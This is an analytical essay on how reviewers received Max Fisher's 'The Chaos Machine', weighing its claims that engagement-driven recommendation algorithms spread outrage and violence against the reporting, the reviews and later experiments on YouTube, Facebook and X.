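# The critical reception of Max Fisher's The Chaos Machine

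## What the book argues and what evidence it offers

In his 2022 book *The Chaos Machine*, the journalist Max Fisher argues that Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and similar companies built systems to hold people's attention, and that these systems spread outrage, extremism and, in some countries, mass violence. Reviewers disagreed about whether the evidence supports such a broad claim.

Fisher came to the subject from foreign reporting. Before joining the New York Times in 2016, he started an international section at The Atlantic and a foreign news blog at the Washington Post, and helped found the news site Vox, according to a biography published by the bookseller Abbey's. He told the newsletter writer Walt Hickey in *Max Fisher on The Chaos Machine* that he had thought of platforms as "just websites" until he went to Myanmar to report on the genocide, about a year after Donald Trump's election.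 The book grew out of a series on social media and violence that he began for the Times in 2018.

The Times staff were finalists for the 2019 Pulitzer Prize in national reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation (2019) praises their work on how Facebook and other technology firms let misinformation spread and failed to protect private data. Harvey (2022), in *The Inside Story of How Social Media Rewired Our Minds*, calls Fisher a "Pulitzer Prize finalist", which refers to his share in this joint entry, as the citation names no individual Times reporter. Little, Brown published the book in the United States on 6 September 2022, and Quercus published it in Britain the same day, at £20.

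### The argument, step by step

Fisher begins with how social media companies make money: they depend on advertising, so their income depends on how long people stay. In Science Friday's *Inside The 'Chaos Machine' Of Social Media* (2023), a radio interview, he adds that venture capital investors wanted a fast sale at a high price, and that the way to get one was to sign up as many users as possible. Within a few years, he says, the companies had nearly used up the attention people had to give, and they turned to increasingly sophisticated technology to win a larger share of it. They measure their success by engagement, meaning clicks, comments, shares and time spent.

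Fisher focuses most on the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. Miller's *Are You Outraged Yet?* lists Facebook's news feed, YouTube's recommended videos and Twitter's curated timeline as examples. Engineers give the software a target, such as time spent on the site, and it shifts its choices towards whatever has kept people there before. It can therefore promote outrage without anyone intending it to. Fisher told Science Friday that there is no "big dial in Silicon Valley" that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, is turning up.

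Fisher argues that outrage holds people's attention because they evolved to live in groups and cannot easily ignore a sign that their own group is in danger. In MPR News' *How the polarizing effect of social media is speeding up*, he gives the example of a parent looking up vaccines. Plain health information answers the question and the parent leaves, while a video telling worried mothers that outsiders threaten their children gives the parent a reason to come back.

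Fisher uses a hypothetical example to show how a feed could grow angrier over time. Suppose the people you follow write 200 posts a day and you have time to read 100. If the platform favours anger, you see the angriest half. A year later they write 400 and you still read 100, so you see the angriest quarter. The year after that, you see the angriest eighth. Fisher doesn't support the example with measurements, and the figures hold only if the feed sorts strictly by outrage and the number of posts doubles every year. A weaker preference for outrage would have a weaker effect. The example still shows how someone's picture of their community could grow angrier even if the community did not change.

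In a passage quoted in Schreiner's review, Fisher writes that between 2016 and 2017 YouTube added a system called Reinforce, which steered people into kinds of video they had not looked for. He writes that users "consistently migrate from milder to more extreme content". A sequence of recommendations said to lead users in this direction is called the rabbit hole, and Fisher gives a chapter that name.

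Users then change their own behaviour. Fisher relies on an experiment in which researchers measured how prone each participant was to outrage, then had some of them send an outraged post on a mock version of Twitter and watch it collect likes and shares. After a few rounds, these participants wanted to send more such posts, including those who had shown little inclination to outrage at the start. Fisher adds that they also became quicker to anger offline. He told Hickey that he cites this study more than any other in the book.

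Fisher told MPR News that the effect on "the overwhelming majority of us" is subtle: more readiness to feel outrage, and a harsher view of people on the other political side, which researchers call affective polarization. The danger comes from how many people are affected and where they live. Fisher and his Times colleague Amanda Taub had already argued in 2018 that promoting whatever keeps users longest could do particular damage in countries with weak institutions. Fisher says that in several such countries, people went from angry posts to riots.

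### Two claims about causes

Fisher makes two claims about what platforms cause, and reviewers tend to conflate them. The first is that platforms worsen existing hatreds through amplification, meaning they show content to more people than would otherwise have seen it. The second is that platforms create beliefs, identities and movements that would not exist without them. Proving the first claim would fall far short of proving the second.

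Fisher says that platforms worsen what is already there. In the prologue, published as *How Big Tech's Obsession With Engagement Destabilized Society*, he writes that Silicon Valley "can hardly be blamed" for human psychological weakness, or for the deep cultural polarization that "primed users" to fight online. He calls the companies "a partial culprit". A chapter title, "The Germs and the Wind", echoes a Sri Lankan politician who told him, "The germs are ours, but Facebook is the wind." When Hickey asked him about polarization in America, he guessed that it had thirty causes, all multiplying one another and none of them "the sole cause and driver". On this evidence, he does not hold a monocausal explanation, one that traces an outcome with several causes to only one of them. In a review of the book, Glor (2025) finds the same concession near the end, where Fisher says that the online extremism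 of 2020 drew on the pandemic, white backlash and Trump, all of which existed apart from social media.

Elsewhere he goes further. The prologue has "Facebook-born atrocities and cults", and harms "often ginned up by the platform itself". Of Myanmar he told Hickey that Facebook was drawing out of people something that "had not been there just a few years before". In the same interview he said that platforms "create very specific kinds of identity", with QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, as the extreme case. (The best-known phrase of this sort in the prologue, that Facebook's products "exacerbated, or even caused" turmoil around the world, reports the belief of the man who leaked documents to Fisher. Fisher does not put it forward there as his own finding.)

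QAnon is an awkward example of Facebook creating a belief, because by Fisher's own account the rumour first appeared on the message board 4chan. He writes that Facebook's recommendations then promoted QAnon groups to huge numbers of readers, until the following was "the size of a minor political party". So Facebook may have turned an existing rumour into a mass movement.

The same goes for a rumour in Indonesia that strangers were kidnapping children for their organs. In the prologue Fisher writes that nine villages separately formed mobs and attacked passers-by, and that the rumour seemed to emerge "as if from the platform itself". In his own summary of *The Chaos Machine*, written for a book club, he counts seven villages and traces the rumour to a small account with almost no audience, whose post the platform then pushed to a great many people. In this version the platform amplified the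 rumour, and the scale of that amplification may have been what led to mob violence.

The argument depends largely on whether Facebook is supposed to have caused new violence or new hatred. In 2018, as NextDraft's *Matchbook* records, Fisher wrote that he and Taub had been looking for violence linked to Facebook "that wouldn't have occurred otherwise". Facebook could cause such violence by spreading existing hatred widely enough. To show that the hatred itself was new, Fisher would need to know what people believed before the platform arrived, which is much harder to find out. Miller gives both versions in one review, writing that Fisher never accuses the companies of conjuring hatred from nothing, but also that their products have "actually created" reality for their users.

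### The evidence

Fisher draws on his own on-the-ground reporting, leaked documents, interviews with insiders and academic studies. He relies mostly on the reporting for his claims about violence.

In March 2018, Buddhist mobs in Sri Lanka attacked Muslims, burned mosques and killed at least one person. *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match* (Taub and Fisher, 2018) describes a later visit to a house at the end of a mountain road, with no running water but many smartphones, where thirteen members of one family were following Facebook. A relative, a truck driver, had died after a beating that the authorities called a traffic dispute. The family believed a story on Facebook that his attackers belonged to a Muslim plot to wipe out the country's Buddhists. Miller, retelling the case from the book, notes that the government's information chief was reduced to begging Facebook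 for help through its online submission box.

The reporters concluded that the news feed had played "a central role in nearly every step from rumor to killing". The family's story supports part of that conclusion. They believed the rumours, shared the memes and spoke of revenge, but stayed at home. Others planned the attacks in Facebook groups, urged on by extremists with large followings. A platform with no recommendation algorithm could host groups like those, so the case is clearer evidence of what Facebook made possible than of what the algorithm did.

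Myanmar is the gravest case. Fisher first went there in 2014, as American technology companies were arriving. Facebook struck deals with phone carriers so that new phones came with its app installed and people could use it without using up their data. Most buyers had never owned a phone, and many came to think that Facebook was the internet. Fisher told Science Friday that previously obscure rumours and hate groups then "exploded", that mobs attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and that the companies received repeated warnings before the genocide of 2017. He added that Facebook was "not the only cause". His argument relies heavily on the hatred following the arrival of the phones, but Miller traces hostility to the Rohingya to the early twentieth century and says communal tensions flared in 2012, two years before the arrival that Fisher describes.

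The Brazil case shows the algorithm's role most directly. Fisher and Taub (2019) reported that YouTube had steered Brazilians towards far-right and conspiracy channels. Their article, reprinted by SBS as *How YouTube radicalised Brazil*, opens with a teenager who used the site to learn guitar. YouTube recommended an amateur teacher who also posted far-right rants, and later Jair Bolsonaro, a marginal politician who went on to become president. Doctors in Maceió described patients who refused vaccines and mosquito larvicide because YouTube videos blamed them for Zika.

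The reporters also drew on a test by Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who programmed a server in Brazil to open a popular channel or search term, follow YouTube's top recommendations, then follow the recommendations on those, thousands of times over. Videos on politics, and even entertainment, often led to right-wing channels full of conspiracy theories, and one far-right channel led to many more. YouTube disputed the method and said its internal data contradicted the result, but declined to provide the data. The test shows what YouTube recommended, but not how many Brazilians followed those recommendations or how many would have found Bolsonaro anyway in a year when, according to the article, the country's political system had collapsed.

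The leaked documents came from a man Fisher calls Jacob, who worked for a contractor that reviewed posts for Facebook. Jacob copied more than 1,400 pages of internal rules and training material, and Fisher gained access to the company's headquarters in late 2018 because of them. The resulting Times story, *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, identified gaps, biases and outright errors in the documents, according to the Benton Institute's summary. The rules cover what moderators should take down and reveal little about what the software promotes. An internal Facebook presentation from 2018, leaked to the Wall Street Journal, is better evidence of that. In it, the company's researchers warned that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness," but executives shelved the work.

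Jacob, another insider Fisher cites, sensed with his team that more incendiary posts spread more widely, but they were judging from the posts they saw and could not inspect the software. Facebook's head of global policy gave Fisher a different account at headquarters, telling him there was "nothing new about the types of abuse" and that what had changed was the "amplification power" of social media. In effect, she conceded that platforms worsen old problems but denied that they create new ones.

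The academic study Fisher returns to in interviews is an experiment in which researchers had one group of people deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with a group who stayed on. Those who left became happier, by 25 to 40 percent of the effect of therapy. Their polarization on political issues also fell, by about half as much as American polarization had risen between 1996 and 2018. Fisher told Hickey that the researchers warned against concluding that social media was responsible for half the rise. A moment later he suggested that everyone might be "50 percent more polarized" than they would be without Facebook, which is a different and far larger quantity, because half of an increase is not half of the total. The experiment also removed all of Facebook, including friends and groups, so it cannot isolate the effect of the recommendations.

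### HAL and the off switch

Fisher had Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* in mind while he researched the book, and Shaw (2022) observes in *How Social Media Influences Our Behaviour and Vice Vera* that he "repeatedly invokes" it. In the film, HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter, kills members of the crew, and the surviving astronaut disconnects it. The comparison suits Fisher's view that the fault lies in the machine rather than in a few people misusing it. It fits less well in that HAL knows what it is doing, while the recommendation systems Fisher describes pursue a target without understanding what a riot is. He calls the system "a machine with no human driver".

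The comparison also points to Fisher's remedy, which readers interpret differently. Harvey quotes the epilogue's "shut it down" and takes Fisher to mean social media as a whole. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Chaos Machine*, he suggests that society consider closing the big firms, or at least restructuring them. Miller thinks he proposes switching off the recommendation algorithms, and quotes a closing passage in which Fisher accepts that the internet would be less engaging but expects "fewer families burned alive in their homes".

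In interviews, Fisher supported the narrower reading. He told MPR News that the experts he consulted always proposed some version of turning it off, by which they meant removing the algorithm and the public count of likes, "not shuttering the website". People could still post, follow one another and read. Jack Dorsey, a former head of Twitter, had raised the idea of removing the like count. In remarks to ABC News that NAB Amplify collected, Fisher called the changes "relatively easy" in theory but predicted that the companies would not make them.

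Fisher is less sure what governments should do. He usually compares social media to cigarettes, because tobacco firms also sold an addictive product and kept quiet about their own researchers' findings. He told Science Friday that regulators might treat platforms the same way and make them harder to access, or they might change the companies' incentives so that a less harmful kind of social media could be profitable. In March 2023 he thought it "too early to say" which approach was right.

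## What newspaper, magazine and trade reviewers said

Most reviewers recommended *The Chaos Machine*, though several had reservations. Kirkus and Publishers Weekly reviewed it in May 2022 and Library Journal in July, in short trade reviews that help booksellers and librarians decide what to order. Newspaper and magazine reviews followed from September. The only outright hostile review found is Harvey's, published on a small website in October 2022, and none seems to have appeared in a major newspaper or magazine.

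### Reporting and access

Carl Miller, in the British magazine Literary Review, most admires Fisher's first-hand reporting. He writes that the prose "really crackles" in the scenes with the doctors in Maceió and with the family in Sri Lanka who could recite Facebook memes word for word. He also picks out posts that extremists in Sri Lanka were sharing, which showed makeshift weapons and a list of targets, with two mosques marked "tonight" and another two "tomorrow". Such posts make it hard to argue that the planning was hidden from Facebook, whatever part the recommendation algorithm played in spreading it.

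Other reviewers praised the amount of research. The Kirkus reviewer mentions "dozens of interviews", while Chad Statler, in a starred Library Journal review that Barnes & Noble reprints, mentions hundreds, along with court records. In *'The Chaos Machine,' by Max Fisher*, a short notice in the Minnesota Star Tribune, Dickison (2023) calls the book "exhaustively documented". Harvey also finds the 32 pages of notes impressive, though she disagrees with what Fisher concludes from his sources.

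In a review for the Irish Independent, excerpted on the review-collecting website Book Marks, Mary McGill writes that Fisher's "rare access to social media executives" is revealing. Miller repeats a 2013 remark by Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, that the service had spread to "languages and cultures we don't understand". Miller thinks such ignorance explains only part of what went wrong, and blames the rest on "wilful myopia", given the warnings the companies had received. The Kirkus reviewer agrees, and says that Facebook's leaders kept promising to deal with problems and never did.

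### One line through many events

Several reviewers valued the book mainly for bringing together a scattered subject. Publishers Weekly notes "no shortage of books lamenting the evils of social media" and recommends this one as a "one-stop shop". The book covers everything from the software to the notifications that companies send to bring people back, which Fisher compares to a casino's unpredictable rewards. Booklist, in a review that Book Marks also excerpts, praises the "lucid, clear explanations" and expects readers to question their own use of social media.

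McGill thinks the book's greatest achievement may be tracing very different events back to the design of platforms. Her examples include QAnon, the unrest in Myanmar, anti-vaccine groups on Facebook and Gamergate, the 2014 campaign of harassment against women in video games. Miller says no earlier book shows so clearly how the contest for attention leads, through recommendation algorithms, to radicalization. Tamsin Shaw, a philosopher who reviewed the book for the New York Times, found the connections it draws "utterly convincing", as quoted by Barnes & Noble.

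The sceptics distrust the same thing these reviewers admire, which is how Fisher connects very different events. McGill writes of "seemingly disparate phenomena", and Harvey of "an avalanche of disparate events" that Fisher has gathered to back up his ideas. Linking a quarrel over video games to a massacre in Myanmar is illuminating if the same mechanism was at work in both, but misleading if each had mainly local causes. Fisher's clarity may be part of the problem, because a single explanation is much easier to follow than the thirty interacting causes he once guessed at for American polarization.

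### Does he overstate the case?

Tom Scocca pressed this point in the online magazine Air Mail. His review opens with a story from the book about Facebook's news feed, introduced in 2006, which showed users everything their friends had done on the site. It quickly filled with notices of friends joining groups such as "Against News Feed" and "I HATE FACEBOOK". Scocca calls the feed its own first victim. The story complicates Fisher's argument a little, because the early feed, as Scocca describes it, listed everything, so the protest could spread without any software choosing the angriest posts.

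Later in the review, in a passage that Book Marks excerpts, Scocca points out that the Khmer Rouge and the Turks carried out genocides without Facebook, and that lynch mobs existed long before Twitter mobs. These examples show that mass violence doesn't need a platform, but Fisher never claims it does, and they leave open whether Facebook made the violence in Myanmar more likely or worse. Scocca makes a stronger objection when he says he expects that separating the causes will take "years of work" and intellectual tools beyond those of a programmer or a newspaper reporter. A reporter can find out after a riot what the rioters had been reading, but has no otherwise identical town without Facebook for comparison. Scocca still credits Fisher with documenting the "inexorable perversity of the algorithms".

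Miller and Dickison weren't responding to Scocca, but both make points that could serve as a reply. Miller reads Fisher as claiming only that the companies exploit and worsen "hatreds that already exist". Dickison says Fisher stresses that the underlying problems had always been there, and quotes him as writing that social media "exacerbated them all, in some cases drastically". That answers the historical examples, but it doesn't account for the passages in which Fisher credits platforms with creating beliefs and identities. Dickison herself reports a stronger claim a few lines earlier, that a "doom-loop" of polarization and misinformation led to Trump's election. The two claims can be reconciled, since a small push can decide a close election, but a reader could easily come away with only the stronger one.

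Quercus, the British publisher, encourages that reading on its sales page, *The Chaos Machine is an essential book for our times*, which describes "how the world was driven mad by social media". The page lists the elections of Trump and Bolsonaro, the genocide in Myanmar and conspiracy theories about COVID-19 as products of a breakdown "driven by the apps, companies and algorithms". The charge that Fisher blames a single cause fits this description better than it fits the book, in which he makes the concessions that Miller and Dickison noticed.

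Some of the disagreement is about tone. The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books calls the book "urgent" but complains of "overly dramatic language", since the facts are frightening enough without it. McGill allows that "in less assured hands" the argument might have read as hyperbole, close in pitch to the online shouting it describes, but she answers that Fisher is a seasoned journalist who argues well. Harvey doesn't think readers should believe his theories because of his reputation and long notes. Fisher's experience is a better reason to trust his account of what he saw in Sri Lanka than his account of what caused it.

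### Harvey's complaints about the studies

Harvey checks Fisher's use of research more closely than the other reviewers do, and accuses him of sometimes mistaking correlation for causation. One of her examples is a German study that, as she describes it, found that hostility to refugees among Facebook users eased during internet outages. She treats this as a mere correlation, which seems too harsh. If the outages had nothing to do with refugees, the drop in hostility is better evidence of causation than a simple link between Facebook use and hostility would be. But an outage cuts off the whole internet, so the drop may not be due to losing Facebook in particular.

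She also objects to his use of the experiment on leaving Facebook, arguing that many other things could have made people happier. This is her weakest point, because if people are randomly assigned to leave or stay, other influences should affect both groups about equally.

Harvey also objects to Fisher's claim that studies of bullying show teenagers bullying others because their morals had been corrupted. She says the researchers only identified potential leaders among the teenagers, asked them to set an example against bullying, and recorded how much bullying changed, without measuring anyone's morality. If her description is correct, the studies show that people copy influential peers, and the claim about corrupted morals is Fisher's own interpretation.

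### The users who aren't manipulated

Shaw accepts Fisher's account of the algorithms but thinks his account of the mind is incomplete. In the Book Marks excerpt from her review, she writes that human judgment and morality "aren't reducible to instinctual drives that can be manipulated". She therefore wants to know what makes some people easy to manipulate and what in the mind's "wiring" protects others, including people immersed in social media.

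The question matters because Fisher's argument rests on an instinct that everyone shares. Such an instinct could explain why outrage holds attention in so many countries, but not why only one of two neighbours with much the same feed joins a mob. Fisher gives a partial answer, which both Miller and the New York Journal of Books reviewer mention, that the people drawn in are often lonely or without purpose, and not especially hateful to begin with. This helps to explain who is vulnerable, but is less help in explaining why other lonely people use the same platforms and come to no harm.

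He could also point to the outrage experiment and reply that hardly anyone is wholly immune and that resistance is a matter of degree. Harvey makes a similar point against him, writing that social media use, like most human behaviour, "falls along a continuum". The AudioFile reviewer, whose notice of the audiobook also appears on Barnes & Noble's page, took away a less moderate message, writing that a steady diet of clickbait can manipulate "the average apolitical person" into extreme positions. If that were the usual result, there would be far more extremists than there are.

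Fisher wants to change the software, but Shaw's question leads her to propose making people harder to manipulate, through education, critical thinking and a better "information environment". The two plans overlap, because any large improvement to that environment would require changing what platforms promote. She believes societies have the means to carry out her plan if the political will exists and the chaos machine hasn't already wrecked the political system.

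### Right and left

The Kirkus reviewer admires Fisher's reporting but finds his "liberal perspective" too evident at times. The reviewer writes that the mere mention of Trump often makes Fisher "splutter with indignation", and that he has much to say about right-wing groups and little about those on the left. Harvey makes the same complaint more angrily and wonders whether he can be objective at all. She counts almost 50 references to Facebook and Zuckerberg in the notes and takes this as a sign of contempt, though the number could equally reflect the book's focus on Facebook. Her criticism of his language is more convincing. She quotes phrases he uses of social media engineers, such as "male geek misanthropic ideal" and "Asperger's-like social ineptitude", and says he writes with some of the divisiveness he blames on platforms.

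The New York Journal of Books reviewer notices the same imbalance but assumes that the algorithms radicalize the right much more than the left, and regrets that Fisher never explains why. If that assumption is correct, an accurate book would include more about the right. But if the software pushes both sides about equally, the imbalance comes from Fisher's choice of examples, as Kirkus and Harvey suspect. Deciding between these explanations would require measurements of what platforms recommend to people on each side, which none of these reviewers offers.

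The complaint also applies mainly to the American chapters. In Myanmar and Sri Lanka, the attackers and their victims were divided by religion and ethnicity, so it's unclear which left-wing groups Fisher should have included.

### Doubts about the cure

Kirkus's reviewer calls closing or restructuring the big firms "a sensible idea worth discussing" but says the industry's power makes it unlikely. Miller, who reads the proposal more narrowly, ends by wishing that "the cure didn't feel quite so unlikely". Neither argues that it would fail if tried, and Fisher is just as doubtful that the companies will act.

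Harvey is the only reviewer who thinks the remedy itself is wrong. She calls it "drastic" and "unworkable", and recalls the outcry when Facebook blocked news in Australia during a dispute over regulation. That is a fair warning about closing a service people depend on, but it has little bearing on the milder proposal Fisher defended in interviews, which would leave the sites running. Harvey would rather blame the whole internet, since she considers social media just one part of it, and she says that shutting off either is no longer an option. But the internet is an even broader cause than the one she accuses Fisher of exaggerating, and its role would be harder to test.

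McGill was more hopeful and counted the book among works of journalism that offer "potential solutions". The New York Journal of Books reviewer found the ending "somewhat jarring" and thought it could almost leave the impression that Joe Biden's election had made the problems disappear. The AudioFile reviewer, by contrast, noted that the story stops with the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 "but the algorithms go on". Dickison, writing after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, foresaw a sequel.

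### What the publishers chose to quote

Hachette, the American publisher, correctly describes the book as a finalist for the Helen Bernstein award at the top of its page for the 2023 paperback. The New York Public Library (2023), which gives the award, named five finalists after a committee of eleven had read more than 110 books. Ben Rawlence won with *The Treeline*. The prize is for working journalists whose books raise awareness of important issues, so being a finalist recognises Fisher's journalism but doesn't establish that he is right about causes.

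Directly below the award, Hachette quotes the New York Times on the book's "authoritative and devastating account of the impacts of social media". Shaw used those words in passing, in her opening sentence about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The longer quotation at Barnes & Noble turns them into a complete sentence beginning "The Chaos Machine is", which she didn't write, although it keeps her meaning. Neither quotation includes her question about the users who resist manipulation. Fisher was a Times reporter, so the praise is credited to his own employer. There is no sign that this softened Shaw's judgment, and she did criticize the book's psychology.

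The publisher quoted Kirkus more selectively. The quotation joins four pieces of the review, moves the closing line to the front, and omits both the criticism of Fisher's politics and the doubt about his remedy. Barnes & Noble prints the whole review further down the same page. Quercus's page has only an excerpt from Miller's review, which includes his line about coming "face to face with chaos machines" and stops just before the sentence in which he doubts the cure.

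McGill's praise needed little trimming. The quotation at Barnes & Noble starts after her remark about hyperbole and omits her list of examples from the middle of a sentence without marking the cut. Quercus changes her "discomforting" to "discomfiting". Two other quotations reveal less about what the reviewers thought. The New Yorker's is almost all summary, and "sobering" is its only word of judgment. Simon Parkin reviewed the book for The Guardian, whose quotation is a single line calling it "a stark warning" about how far Facebook and its rivals distort people's view of reality.

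The Air Mail quotation at Barnes & Noble differs most from the text on Book Marks. On Book Marks, Scocca credits Fisher with a chilling record of "the events and the cultural and commercial imperatives behind them", which Barnes & Noble gives as "the cultural and commercial imperatives behind violent events". Book Marks marks its cuts with dots and the Barnes & Noble version marks no changes, so the publisher probably reworded it, perhaps to make clear what "them" refers to. The rewording changes the meaning very little. Dropping Scocca's first word, "Still", changes it more, because he had just explained how much about the causes remained unknown.

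## What research shows about the disputed claims

Scocca thought it would take years to separate the effects of social media from those of everything else. Researchers have made progress, much of it after the book came out. They have tested Fisher's claims about YouTube and about polarization fairly directly, though mostly on Americans. His claim about violence is much harder to test.

### YouTube's rabbit holes

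Researchers usually study YouTube in one of two ways. In an audit, they program accounts to watch videos by a fixed rule and record what YouTube recommends. The Brazilian test that Fisher reported was an audit, so it could not show what real viewers chose. In a panel study, researchers track what real people watch, but they usually can't see what else YouTube recommended or know what those people would have watched without its recommendations.

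In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to log the YouTube videos that 1,181 consenting Americans watched from July to December 2020, and the recommendations that appeared beside them. The team sorted channels using lists from earlier research. "Alternative" channels included Joe Rogan's, and "extremist" ones included that of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

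The researchers then counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time. During the study, 7.3 percent of participants followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, and 5.4 percent followed one to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching. The figure fell to 4.7 percent when the researchers excluded people who already subscribed to the recommended channel, and to 3 percent when they excluded those who subscribed to any channel of that type. Only 1 percent reached an extremist channel in this way. Eighty percent of extremist viewing time came from 0.6 percent of participants.

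These results don't fit Fisher's statement that users "consistently migrate" to more extreme content. But they cover 2020, and YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, after the period Fisher was writing about. The company said the changes halved the time people spent watching "borderline" videos it had recommended. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had checked this independently against viewing data. If the figure is roughly right, YouTube had been steering people towards a good deal of this material before the changes. Chen and colleagues also call their 3 percent a lower bound and say the most susceptible viewers may have become radicals before the study began.

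*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the algorithm's effect. The researchers took 125 real viewing histories, most of them from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube would treat them as the same person. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions: one took the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video. The researchers then subtracted the partisanship of what these three accounts watched from that of what the person watched. A positive result means that the person's videos were more partisan than those YouTube's suggestions alone would have supplied.

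The result was positive under all three rules, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When an account switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, although a few remained on the homepage. The team concludes that since 2019 the recommendations have, if anything, moderated what people watch. One weakness is that the histories came from people who already used YouTube, so their "preference" may include tastes they picked up from earlier recommendations. Another is that no one can repeat the test on the old software.

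Two other studies use data from the years Fisher describes. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly six million commenters across 349 channels and found that people who commented on milder channels of the "alt-lite" and "intellectual dark web" were more likely to comment later on far-right ones. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats this as confirmation of the early stories about radicalization. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, are more cautious, because the method can't separate the algorithm's influence from the commenters' own tastes. The other study, an earlier one by Hosseinmardi's group, used browsing records from 2016 to 2019 and found that, on average, people's viewing of radical videos did not increase over time or during longer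 sessions. A minority probably did move towards the extreme, but "consistently" wrongly suggests that this was usual.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether slanted recommendations change minds. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, some participants chose from recommendations that mostly agreed with the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. In the fourth, participants watched a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or grew more so. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Sessions lasted half an hour at most, so the experiments can't rule out an effect that builds up over years. They also can't rule out an effect on a few vulnerable people.

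The newer audits have mixed results. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. This is compatible with Hosseinmardi's result, since recommendations can get worse as a viewer follows them and still be milder than what a committed far-right viewer would pick. The result for right-leaning accounts also gives Fisher some defence against the complaint that he unfairly singles out the right.

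*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) describes a drift in YouTube's short clips from political topics, such as Taiwan's election, towards entertainment. By contrast, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) reports a drift towards political extremes in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Its automated accounts had no viewing history, started from a random news video and let autoplay choose the next four, which few real viewers would do. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) add in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* that Google also tracks what real people read on news sites, which earlier audits using bots left out.

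### Polarization in America

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics run experiments on users' feeds around the 2020 presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, which cut such posts from 54 to 36 percent of what people saw. None of eight attitudes changed measurably, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

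A companion experiment replaced the algorithm's ranking with chronological order. It also had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), even though people used the platforms less.

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), the project's latest paper, is about pages, groups and websites that repeatedly posted falsehoods. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, summarizes its results and limits in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026). These sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median American Facebook user saw. But for the most exposed 2.5 percent, or nearly six million accounts, they supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content from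 pages and groups. For three months, the researchers removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, and none of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed.

Rizoiu thinks the study is good science but easy to misuse. The change removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Meta had also introduced 63 emergency measures around the election to slow the spread of falsehoods, so the volunteers in the comparison group weren't using Facebook as it normally ran. Those measures also affected the other 2020 experiments, which ran over the same months, so they provide little evidence about the less restrained Facebook of 2016 or 2017.

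Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, so they didn't need the company's cooperation. For a week in the summer of 2024, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down for some of the 1,256 participants. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The team equates this with roughly three years' growth in American partisan animosity. The study is the best support so far for Fisher's claim about feeds and polarization, although the estimates are only just distinguishable from zero and the team did not test whether the change lasted.

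The same experiment gives less support to Fisher's explanation that platforms promote outrage because it keeps people there. Moving the hostile posts made no significant difference to how long people stayed or how often they liked and shared posts, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. Political posts in general did draw more engagement than other posts, so software designed to increase engagement might still promote the hostile ones along with the rest. If the result holds elsewhere, companies could tone down their feeds without losing much engagement, which would make Fisher's remedy easier than he thinks.

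In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

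This makes Meta's experiments less reassuring, because switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. It also suggests that the "off switch" Fisher favours would work slowly at best. But switching between feeds in either direction did not change affective polarization, so X's algorithm altered opinions without making people like the other side any less. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and because they had left X's default setting, they may respond differently from people who never changed it.

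### Are algorithms scapegoats?

In *Scapegoating the Algorithm* (2025), the philosopher Dan Williams argued that social media is probably not the main cause of America's political and informational troubles. He doesn't mention Fisher or his book. He disputes the more general story that platforms work like "technological wrecking balls", but accepts that they may speed up harmful trends and help some people to radicalize.

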